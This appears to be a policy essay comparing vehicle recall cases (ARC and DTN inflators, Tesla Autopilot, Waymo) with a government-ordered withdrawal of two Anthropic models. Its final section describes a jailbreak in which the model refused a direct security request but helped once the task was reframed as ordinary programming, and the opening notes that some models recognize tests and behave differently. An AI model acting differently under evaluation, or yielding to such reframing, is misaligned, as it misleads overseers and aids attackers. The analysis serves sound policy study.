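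When people keep reporting failures that tests cannot reproduce, the regulator should first ask whether the tests could have detected them. This is harder to judge with AI because some models recognize tests and behave differently in them. If the tests were too weak, the regulator should conclude that the cause is unknown and keep the case open while the developer improves its records. An unknown cause is not enough for a recall, but it can justify a precaution that works whatever the cause. Toyota added software to some of the recalled cars that returns the engine to idle when the driver presses both pedals. NASA called this kind of override "a broad defense" against electronic, software and mechanical failures. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a control outside the model that lets the user immediately cut off the agent's access to other systems.

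## Air bag inflators: how few failures can justify a recall

Air bag inflator failures were unmistakable but very rare, whereas in the Toyota case NHTSA had thousands of complaints that it could not trace to an electronic fault. An inflator is the metal canister that fills an air bag with gas in a crash. Some burst instead and throw metal at the people in the car. After seven ruptures in the United States, NHTSA sought the recall of tens of millions of inflators designed by ARC Automotive, a Tennessee supplier, but it has still not ordered a recall. After twelve ruptures of inflators marked with the initials of a Chinese company, DTN, NHTSA issued its first recall order in decades, though few owners are likely to get a free repair.

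### How an ARC inflator bursts

An ARC inflator contains pressurized gas and a propellant. In a crash the propellant ignites, and the gas escapes through a single hole at the top of a hollow tube in the middle of the canister. If something blocks the hole, the pressure rises until the canister breaks apart, and half of the tube may shoot through the air bag.

NHTSA suspected the welding. ARC joined the parts by friction welding, which spins one piece against another until the metal melts. This leaves a residue, called weld flash or weld slag, along the seam. NHTSA thought that loose slag could block the hole and that some welds were too weak.

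The agency opened a Preliminary Evaluation in July 2015 and an Engineering Analysis in August 2016, a few weeks after a rupture killed a driver in Canada. In April 2023 it asked ARC to recall 67 million inflators. ARC refused and, according to Bloomberg's *US Urges Recall of 67 Million Air Bag Parts in Safety Mess* (2023), did not believe that NHTSA could force it to carry out a recall. In September 2023, NHTSA made an initial decision covering about 52 million inflators. It restated its case in a supplemental decision in the Federal Register (2024), which put the number at 51 million, in vehicles from 13 manufacturers. By then the agency had confirmed seven ruptures on American roads.

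| Rupture | Vehicle | ARC plant | Exit hole afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009, Ohio | 2002 Chrysler Town & Country | Knoxville, Tennessee | Blocked |
| April 2014, New Mexico | 2004 Kia Optima | Knoxville, Tennessee | No blockage visible |
| September 2017, Pennsylvania | 2011 Chevrolet Malibu | Reynosa, Mexico | Probably clear; a weld had failed |
| August 2021, Michigan | 2015 Chevrolet Traverse | Reynosa, Mexico | No blockage visible |
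| October 2021, Kentucky | 2015 Chevrolet Traverse | Reynosa, Mexico | Blocked |
| December 2021, California | 2016 Audi A3 e-Tron | Reynosa, Mexico | Part never found |
| March 2023, Michigan | 2017 Chevrolet Traverse | Reynosa, Mexico | Blocked |

The August 2021 rupture killed Marlene Beaudoin, a mother of 10, in a minor crash. Each of the others injured at least one person.

### Seven in 52 million, or one in 193,000

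ARC argued that seven ruptures among 52 million fitted inflators could not establish a defect. That rate is about one rupture per 7.4 million inflators.

But an inflator can burst only when a crash sets it off, and NHTSA estimated that only about 1.35 million had deployed by the end of 2023. By that estimate, one deployment in 192,829 ended in a rupture, or about 5.2 per million, which is nearly 40 times the first figure. The other 97% of the inflators had never deployed, so counting them as successes makes the product look much safer than it is. It would be easy to make the same mistake with an AI model that gives dangerous help only when someone asks for it, because most users never do.

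Several companies preferred to divide ruptures by the total number of inflators, because that rate reflects both the chance that an inflator deploys and the chance that it ruptures when it does. That rate helps estimate how much harm a recall would prevent, but ruptures per deployment is the better measure of whether the inflators work.

The estimate is rough, however. A year earlier NHTSA had put the number of deployments at 2.6 million, which would halve the rate. With only seven events, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about one in 480,000 to one in 94,000. Even the highest of these rates is less than 1% of the estimated failure rate of the truck wheels in *Wheels*.

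### Can severity make up for rarity?

NHTSA argued that even a very rare failure can justify a recall if it is severe and gives no warning, because the agency weighs severity, frequency and detectability together. Owners cannot detect a bad inflator or protect themselves from it, and a rupture can turn a minor crash into a fatal one. ARC's own risk analysis had given such a rupture the maximum severity score, 10 out of 10. NHTSA also relied on *Quadrajet*, in which the D.C. Circuit ruled against GM even while assuming that very few people would be hurt.

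A comparison with other companies' front air bag inflators also supported the agency. NHTSA found 18 reports of ruptures, not counting inflators made by Takata, whose unstable propellant had already led to the largest auto recall in American history. It then excluded 10 ruptures abroad, six in apparently substandard or imitation inflators, and one in an inflator that a tool seemed to have damaged. That left one rupture, and manufacturers had recalled the vehicles with that type of inflator. The exclusions are reasonable, but NHTSA compared only the number of ruptures and did not estimate how many of the other companies' inflators had deployed.

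The objection about cost was harder to answer. Kiley (2023), in *GM, Ford Say Proposed Airbag Recall Unjustified*, put the price of the recall at up to $10 billion. If the next 1.35 million deployments would cause another seven ruptures, a $10 billion recall would cost about $1.4 billion per rupture prevented, even if every owner took part.

NHTSA replied that the cost balancing in *Wheels* concerned parts that wear out, which inflators do not. It also wrote that it was requiring the companies to notify owners, as in *Quadrajet*. The second reply is weak because an ARC recall would also include free replacements. The case law favors NHTSA's position that a rare but deadly failure can be an unreasonable risk, but none of the three General Motors appeals involved both such a low failure rate and such a high cost.

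### One defect or seven separate mistakes

The companies had already accepted that a single rupture can justify a small recall. BMW recalled 36 vehicles after an inflator from the same production batch as theirs burst in a factory test. GM and Volkswagen also recalled small batches after single ruptures. So the main dispute was over how many other inflators each rupture gave reason to recall.

ARC Automotive described the seven ruptures as "random 'one-off' manufacturing anomalies" and thought the batch recalls had dealt with them. In its reply to the recall request, it objected that NHTSA had no objective engineering finding of a defect, only a hypothesis about weld slag. GM pointed out that X-rays showed no blockage in the inflator that killed Beaudoin, and scans showed none in others from the same batch. GM suggested that excess or low-density propellant might have contributed to some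 ruptures. Carmakers also argued that inflator designs varied between vehicles and that manufacturing methods varied between ARC's plants.

NHTSA answered that a rupture can knock the debris out of the hole, and that *Wheels* does not require an engineering explanation. Both points are correct, but they mainly concern whether the seven inflators were defective. The agency also needed a reason to think the other 51 million were defective, and it cited the friction welding process they all shared. That proves little by itself, because more than 1.3 million inflators that had deployed without bursting had gone through the same process.

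The factory evidence was stronger. Twenty-three inflators had burst in ARC's routine tests, with signs of excess pressure or weak welds similar to those in the seven that burst on the road. In August 2017 ARC began using an automated borescope, a camera that looks inside each inflator for debris. By March 2023, it had rejected 195,166 inflators and found unacceptable debris in inflators from all 20 production lines, across five plants. It is therefore unlikely that slag was confined to a few bad batches.

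Debris alone seldom causes a rupture, though. Manufacturers had collected 918 older inflators from salvage yards and set them off. All 918 deployed normally, including seven with debris near the exit hole. Some companies cited this as evidence that there was no defect, but at NHTSA's estimated rate the test had only about a one in 200 chance of producing a rupture.

### Which inflators to recall

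Seven ruptures are also too few to separate safe inflators from dangerous ones. None of the seven involved the roughly 11 million inflators that another company, Delphi, had made under license. But if Delphi's inflators were as risky as ARC's and deployed as often, there would be about an 18% chance that none of the seven ruptures involved one, so an exemption for Delphi would have had little evidence behind it.

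Three of the seven ruptures were in Chevrolet Traverses. In May 2023 GM recalled 994,763 Traverses and similar Buick and GMC vehicles from model years 2014 to 2017. These made up about 2% of the vehicles in NHTSA's case but had 43% of the ruptures. This cluster is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's position that no group was riskier than the rest, although picking out a cluster afterwards exaggerates its importance. In NHTSA's favor, the other four ruptures were in other models, and the agency noted that after each batch recall, an inflator outside the recalled batch had eventually burst.

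In its supplemental decision, NHTSA wrote that more analysis was unlikely to clarify the unsettled issues much. About four months later it reversed its position, as *U.S. hits pause on massive recall* (Krisher, 2024) reported on December 19. According to TTNews' *NHTSA Retreats From Massive ARC Air Bag Recall*, the agency decided that differences between inflators and between plants might affect "the appropriate scope of any recall", and planned to ask the companies for more information. It did not find that the inflators were safe. In May 2026 Sidley described the matter as still pending, nearly 11 years after the investigation began.

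A recall in stages might have been quicker. NHTSA could have started with the vehicles where the evidence was strongest and required the companies to test the inflators they removed. Setting off a million of them would produce about five ruptures at NHTSA's estimated rate, or more if that group was worse than average. The results could then have justified a wider recall or shown that none was needed. Drivers outside the first stage would have faced the risk in the meantime, as they have anyway.

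### Twelve ruptures and an order in six months

The six imitation inflators that NHTSA left out of its peer comparison probably included some from the DTN case. The agency had learned of five DTN ruptures by July 2024 but did not yet know who had made the parts. It identified the marking "DTN60DB" from photographs and fragments after further deaths in 2025. By February 2026, twelve DTN inflators had ruptured in Chevrolet Malibus and Hyundai Sonatas, killing ten drivers and severely injuring two. In at least ten of the cars, the inflator was a replacement fitted after an earlier crash.

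NHTSA opened an Engineering Analysis on October 21, 2025, without first doing a Preliminary Evaluation. With its *Initial Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* (2026), dated April 2, it also skipped the usual recall request letter and the public meeting, neither of which the law requires. It allowed 15 days for comments and issued its order on April 29.

Jilin Province Detiannuo Safety Technology (DTN) objected that nobody could prove the inflators had caused the deaths, since bad installation or another part might have been responsible. It also believed the inflators were counterfeit, and said it had never sold inflators directly to the American market, apart from some bought by a law firm.

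NHTSA's *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators* answers the first objection with autopsy and police reports. One report describes a cylindrical object marked "DTN60DB" that had caused a fatal neck wound. NHTSA responded to the second objection that it did not matter who had made the inflators. The initial decision had covered inflators "manufactured by DTN", but the final one covers any inflator with the DTN60DB marking or one of two bar code numbers. The change was sensible because a mechanic can check a marking, while NHTSA might never have been able to prove where the parts came from.

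NHTSA could not calculate a failure rate because it did not know how many of these inflators were in the country. It wrote that every one known to have been in a crash had burst, but inflators that worked could be missing from that count because nobody has a reason to look for their marking. The evidence was still strong, because inflators should not burst at all and twelve with the same marking had done so in less than three years.

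### A recall with nobody to carry it out

The order bans the sale and import of the inflators. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Bans Chinese DTN Air Bag Inflators in First Vehicle Equipment Ban* (2026) reported that NHTSA had not banned vehicle equipment for more than two decades. The order also requires every manufacturer and importer to notify owners and provide a remedy, but DTN denies making the inflators, which were probably imported illegally, and NHTSA does not know who imported them.

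NHTSA says in *What to Know*, a page for drivers, that "a traditional recall is unlikely" because there is no list of affected vehicles. Searching by vehicle identification number does not help, since the number is linked to the original parts and not to those a repair shop installed later. Owners have to check their car's history for a crash, theft or air bag deployment, and then pay for an inspection. If a mechanic finds one of the inflators, NHTSA tells them to stop driving the car until the inflator is replaced, also at their own expense. An AI regulator would have similar trouble finding every copy of an open-weight model.

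The ban does not remove inflators that are already in cars. *Eleventh US motorist death tied to banned Chinese air bag component* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that another one killed a driver in Dallas on August 27, 2026. The car was a Chevrolet Equinox, a model with no earlier known rupture, so NHTSA had been right not to limit its decision to Malibus and Sonatas.

### Why one case was so much faster

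Sidley thought the DTN case moved quickly because the danger was urgent and NHTSA could expect little resistance from DTN in American courts. It also suspected that the parts' Chinese origin played a role, given the trade tensions at the time. The DTN decisions were each just over 3,000 words long, compared with more than 21,000 for the supplemental ARC decision. NHTSA had to write the ARC decision for opponents that could afford experts and might challenge it in court.

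Resistance explains only part of the difference. The DTN ruptures killed ten people in under three years, while the ARC ruptures had killed one person in the United States in 14 years. A DTN ban also cost legitimate businesses little, because nobody openly defended the right to sell the parts. And the six months exclude most of the time NHTSA needed to identify the problem, since the first complaint arrived in June 2023, almost three years before the order.

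NHTSA therefore obtained its order quickly in the case where hardly anyone could carry it out. In the ARC case, established carmakers could have traced most of the owners and replaced the inflators, but they also had the means and the motive to resist. A recall law for AI could limit such delays by setting a deadline after an initial decision. By then the regulator would have to order a recall, narrow its scope or close the case, unless it could name the evidence it still needed and say when it expected to have it.

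## Tesla Autopilot: driver misuse and repair by software update

Many of the crashes NHTSA studied in its case against Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, happened when the software met a situation it could not handle and the driver, who was supposed to take over, was not paying attention. The case did not depend on anything breaking, whereas a burst inflator has obviously failed, whoever is to blame. NHTSA therefore had to decide whether the crashes were only the drivers' fault or also the result of a defect in the cars. It then had to find out whether Tesla's repair, a software update, had worked.

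### What Autopilot leaves to the driver

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows down for the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla meant Autosteer for controlled-access highways, but drivers could turn it on elsewhere. Autopilot is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of automation, meaning that it steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene. The car monitors whether the driver seems engaged and warns them if not.

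In August 2021 NHTSA opened a Preliminary Evaluation after 11 crashes involving emergency vehicles stopped on the road. Early findings suggested that careless drivers were not the only problem. According to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*, video showed that the emergency scenes were visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In 11 crashes with suitable data, the drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action in the last few seconds. Nine of those 11 cars gave no alert until the final minute, and four gave none at all. NHTSA moved to an Engineering Analysis (EA22-002) in June 2022.

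### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

The agency reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it set aside 489 of them, mostly because there was too little data, the other vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not on. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

- in 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver had time to avoid or at least brake for;
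- in 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road and left its lane;
- in 111, the driver had turned the wheel and switched off Autosteer, apparently without realizing it, while the cruise control kept the car moving.

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the hazard was visible in 109 of them. In 59 of the 109, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those 59, at least ten seconds before. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked only in the last second.

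The most damaging finding for Tesla was that these drivers had satisfied the car's attention checks without watching the road. They had not done so by tricking the monitoring, which Tesla could have called abuse. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with a system that did much of the driving.

NHTSA could not say how often cars on Autopilot crashed. Tesla mostly received crash data only when an air bag or similar device went off, and air bags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Most other manufacturers relied on customers to tell them about crashes. Crash totals would have reflected differences in reporting as much as differences in safety, so NHTSA compared designs and called Tesla an "industry outlier". The other systems it tested let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed keeping the car in its lane. Autopilot resisted the driver's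 steering and then switched Autosteer off, which can discourage people from steering at all. Competitors also used names like "assist", whereas "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control.

In court, Tesla could have argued that inattentive people also crash without Autopilot, and that NHTSA had never shown that the system made crashes more frequent. This would have been a serious argument but probably not a sufficient one. Under the X-car ruling, the government could prove an ambiguous failure in two main ways, one of which was to identify a specific fault, and NHTSA had identified one in Autopilot's driver monitoring.

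### When the misuse is the defect

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla wrote that the driver "is the operator of the vehicle" and must keep their attention and hands on the task of driving at all times. It accepted only that, in certain circumstances, Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

Seven years earlier, NHTSA (2016) had taken the view in an enforcement bulletin that software, including later updates, is vehicle equipment, so a dangerous fault in it can require a recall. The agency cited the rule from *Wheels* that foreseeable misuse does not excuse a failure, and applied it to automation. The agency said that if a system lets drivers give up control but does not account for a distracted driver who suddenly has to take it back, that "may also be an unreasonable risk to safety".

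This goes further than *Wheels*, where overloading did not excuse a wheel that broke, but there was no defect unless wheels broke. With Autopilot, the failure to prevent misuse was itself the defect. The extension seems reasonable, because a system that handles most of the driving gives people less reason to watch the road, so its maker helps to cause their inattention. No monitoring will keep every driver alert, so it is still unclear how much prevention is enough. NHTSA's comparison of designs offers a rough minimum, which is that systems that do more of the driving should also do more to keep the driver's attention. AI developers face a similar problem when they tell users to check a model's answers but build a product that people will trust without checking.

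Under the bulletin, NHTSA also treats software more strictly than most parts. Where engineers know the cause of a hazard, the agency considers the software defective even if it has not yet failed on the road. Every car with the same version has the same flaw, so there is less reason to wait for failures to accumulate. But the bulletin is nonbinding guidance, and because Tesla agreed to a recall, NHTSA did not have to defend its theory of Autopilot in court.

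### A recall by software update

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in a series of meetings that began in October 2023. On December 5, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", Tesla decided to carry out a recall to resolve the investigation. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, going back to October 2012. When NHTSA closed the case the following April, it wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion" in the recall filing, even though Tesla had put its disagreement on record. Accepting a recall on these terms saved years of litigation, but it left the design of the repair to a company that did not believe there was a defect.

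Tesla sent the repair over the air, through the cars' own data connections, so nobody had to visit a dealer. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

1. Larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.
2. Stricter checks on attention as the car approaches traffic lights and other traffic controls away from highways.
3. Closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on.
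4. A one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore the warnings.
5. An optional setting under which turning the wheel switches off the cruise control as well as Autosteer. The car then slows noticeably, so the driver realizes that Autopilot has stopped.

The update did not confine Autopilot to the highways Tesla had designed Autosteer for. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, a page for owners, Tesla stressed that the recall would not disable the feature.

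Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had already called the word "recall" anachronistic for such updates in February 2023, when the company recalled 362,758 cars with a test version of its more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving. According to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Full self-driving software may cause crash* (2023), those cars could drive straight on from a turn-only lane or enter an intersection without stopping fully at a stop sign. Musk had a point about how the word sounds, since owners may think they have to take the car in. But if a company could avoid its recall duties by fixing a fault remotely, silent recalls would return and be easier to carry out.

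Over-the-air repair is clearly better at reaching cars. Tesla had updated about 90% of the recalled cars by the first quarter of 2024 and 97.6% by the third, well above the average for vehicle recalls (NHTSA, 2025).

### Did the update work?

NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation on April 25, 2024, and opened another the same day to examine the repair. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 known crashes in cars that already had the update, none with a reported injury.

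The count of twenty crashes is weak evidence by itself. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. Twenty in four and a half months could be an improvement, but the count was preliminary and many cars got the update late. The mix of crashes is slightly more informative. Nine were frontal, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override, almost exactly the proportions NHTSA had found before the recall. None of the update's five changes dealt directly with slippery roads, so if they had sharply reduced crashes caused by inattention, the slippery-road share should have grown. The nearly unchanged mix hints that they did not, but only hints, because there were so few crashes.

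To settle the matter, NHTSA needed crash rates per mile with and without the repair. It asked Tesla for weekly mileage split the same way, the date each car received the update, and the number of warnings the cars had displayed.

The agency also had more direct evidence. With the cabin camera covered, its test center found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on and off, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after releasing it. An inspector can find a new valve years after a dealer fits it, but a software repair can change after the regulator has counted the car as fixed, so the regulator needs to check more than the completion rate.

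NHTSA also asked Tesla why it had not treated two updates left out of the recall as remedies for safety defects. One was meant to reduce crashes from hydroplaning and the other to reduce high-speed crashes in turn lanes. The question matters for any product with frequent updates, because a company can fix a dangerous fault in an ordinary release and never report it.

By December 2026, more than two and a half years later, NHTSA did not appear to have published a conclusion.

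NHTSA has closed other Tesla investigations after software updates, without a recall. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that the agency had found a low demonstrated hazard. Tesla had released an update in early 2022, and according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost (2026), reports of the braking fell from 300 when the investigation opened to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. A fall that large is better evidence of a working repair than a record of installations, although some owners may have got used to the braking or given up complaining. NHTSA also closed an investigation of Smart Summon, which moves a parked car with nobody in the driver's seat, after six updates. The agency made clear that it had not found the feature free of defects, according to Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation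 closed by NHTSA* (2026).

### Full Self-Driving in glare and fog

Full Self-Driving also drives on city streets, but the driver still has to supervise it. It relies on cameras and on software trained on driving data, and it is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating this warning system in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal.

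NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions such as glare or warned the driver only just before impact. This fault is harder to guard against than a blocked camera because the software has to detect that its own view is impaired. A driver who trusts the warnings may assume that the system is working properly when none appears.

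Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. It later analyzed how the new version would have handled the nine known crashes and concluded that the update might have made a difference in three. This is a sensible way to test a repair, but even by Tesla's own analysis, the update would not have helped in the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also acknowledged that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more than nine.

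In March 2026, the agency moved to an Engineering Analysis covering 3.2 million Tesla vehicles (KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*). It was the third open investigation of Full Self-Driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo runs taxis without drivers, so it cannot blame driver inattention. It also owns the cars and can change all of them or take them off the road. That makes it the closest vehicle counterpart to the developer of a hosted AI model.

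| Recall filed | What the cars might do | Cars | Known events | Remedy when filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Pass a stopped school bus | 3,067 | 12 citations | Update already complete |
| May 2026 | Enter a flooded lane | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| July 2026 | Enter freeway construction zones | 3,871 | At least 13 | Update already complete |
| November 2026 | Enter closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving |

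An update can create a defect without adding any obviously dangerous feature, as the school bus case shows. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this caused no trouble until a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software determined that they were in its way. Waymo could date the fault because it knew which version each car was running.

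Before deciding on that recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The comparison is useful for judging overall risk, but it would be a poor test for a defect, because a fleet of robotaxis could be safer than human drivers on average and still repeat one dangerous mistake in every car. Waymo was right to recall the software anyway.

Waymo finished the update on November 17. Palyekar later reported for Reuters that federal accident investigators were examining a January 2026 incident in which Waymo cars passed a stopped school bus in Texas. The update had not ended the behavior, though the cause might have been different this time.

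The flooding recall followed a single event on April 20, 2026, when an empty car detected deep water on a 40-mile-per-hour road, slowed down and kept going. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company that same day restricted driving where such floods were likely, and four days later it decided on a recall, though it had no final fix. A company that controls its fleet can easily impose such a restriction, even if no one knows how to correct the software.

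The problem with freeway construction zones was harder to fix. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted freeway driving, made changes and lifted the restriction. In May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognize the zone, or it gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. By June 29, every driverless car had an update intended to correct both.

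In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, where no one was hurt, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" despite the earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It also filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where someone directs traffic by hand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo had already corrected the second fault, but *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix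 Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported that it had no final repair for the first.

An update to learned behavior may correct the scenes engineers tested but miss others that look much the same to a person, whereas a new steering arm replaces the one that might snap. The recall should therefore describe the defect broadly, as driving into closed lanes, so that a recurrence is evidence that the repair failed. If the description covers only cones arranged as they were in May, each recurrence counts as a new defect and the old repair still looks successful. The regulator should also test the update on scenes that the company did not use to develop it.

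California could restrict Waymo without a finding by NHTSA because driverless taxis need the state's permission to operate. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that the restriction would last until Waymo corrected the problems, so the company has to show that its cars are ready to return.

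## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a deployed AI model withdrawn by government order

On June 12, 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer. Because Anthropic hosts the models, it could take them out of use at once, as Waymo could with its taxis, and it did so within five hours of receiving the department's letter. The department published neither the letter nor its evidence. Most of what is known comes from Anthropic's statements, leaked copies of the letter and unnamed sources, though a few officials later spoke on the record.

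### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released both models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they shared the same underlying model, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use against a system, and an exploit is code that does so. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its program for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

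Fable 5's safeguards were therefore all that kept the public from using the model's hacking ability. Anthropic had trained Fable to decline dangerous requests and had added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look harmful. As a "safety margin", Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It warned at launch that some jailbreaks would still work.

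Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It also says the government explicitly approved the release. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), administration officials said the company had failed to "honor" an executive order of June 2. That order called for a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with the government before release. The scheme did not yet exist, and the order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

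### From Amazon's report to the order

Amazon hosts Anthropic's models on its cloud service and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5 that week and promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he spoke to the same day. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

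Accounts of June 12 conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Commerce Department had never used export law in this way, and lawyers soon questioned whether it could.

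### The government's reasons

The letter gave a legal ground but few facts. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

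David Sacks, who advises the White House on technology, publicly defended the order the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said a trusted partner had got past the barrier between Fable and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious by any definition, and added that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

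Another official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything and that officials had given it no details. Both sides agree that Fable was still running when the letter arrived. If the deadline was 90 minutes, Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new safeguard in time, so it could comply only by withdrawing the models.

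The administration may also have been worried about who was using Mythos. A few weeks earlier, it had asked Anthropic to cut off a foreign telecommunications company it suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic had done so. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic says the White House did not bring up Chinese access in their discussions of the jailbreak. But this worry would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose approved users had little need for a jailbreak. In the letter, the government treated two hazards as one, though the risk of strangers getting past Fable's safeguards calls for a different remedy than the risk of the wrong customers getting Mythos.

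In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), S&P Global (2026) reported. He added that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The government may well have formed a view of the underlying model months earlier, but it had only about a day to assess Amazon's jailbreak, and Kessler did not say that anyone had tested it.

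### What the jailbreak produced

Few outsiders have read Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read it at Anthropic's request, described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems, but cooperated when they framed the task as ordinary programming. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, working by hand and in several steps. Moussouris thought this was exactly the help that defenders need.

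Anthropic's own description became less reassuring. On June 12 the company mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On June 30 it added that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

As its main evidence, the company reported that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all the models it tested (at least eight) could produce the same exploit demonstration. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, made a similar argument in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said Mythos stands out for its ability to turn flaws into fully autonomous attacks, which Amazon did not claim to have achieved with Fable.

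This is a good answer to officials who told Fox Business that the jailbreak had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. But if every model can do a task, Fable's success at it does not show whether the jailbreak would also unlock tasks that only Mythos can do. Finding out would have required trying the jailbreak on those harder tasks with Fable's safeguards running. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it did not describe such a test.

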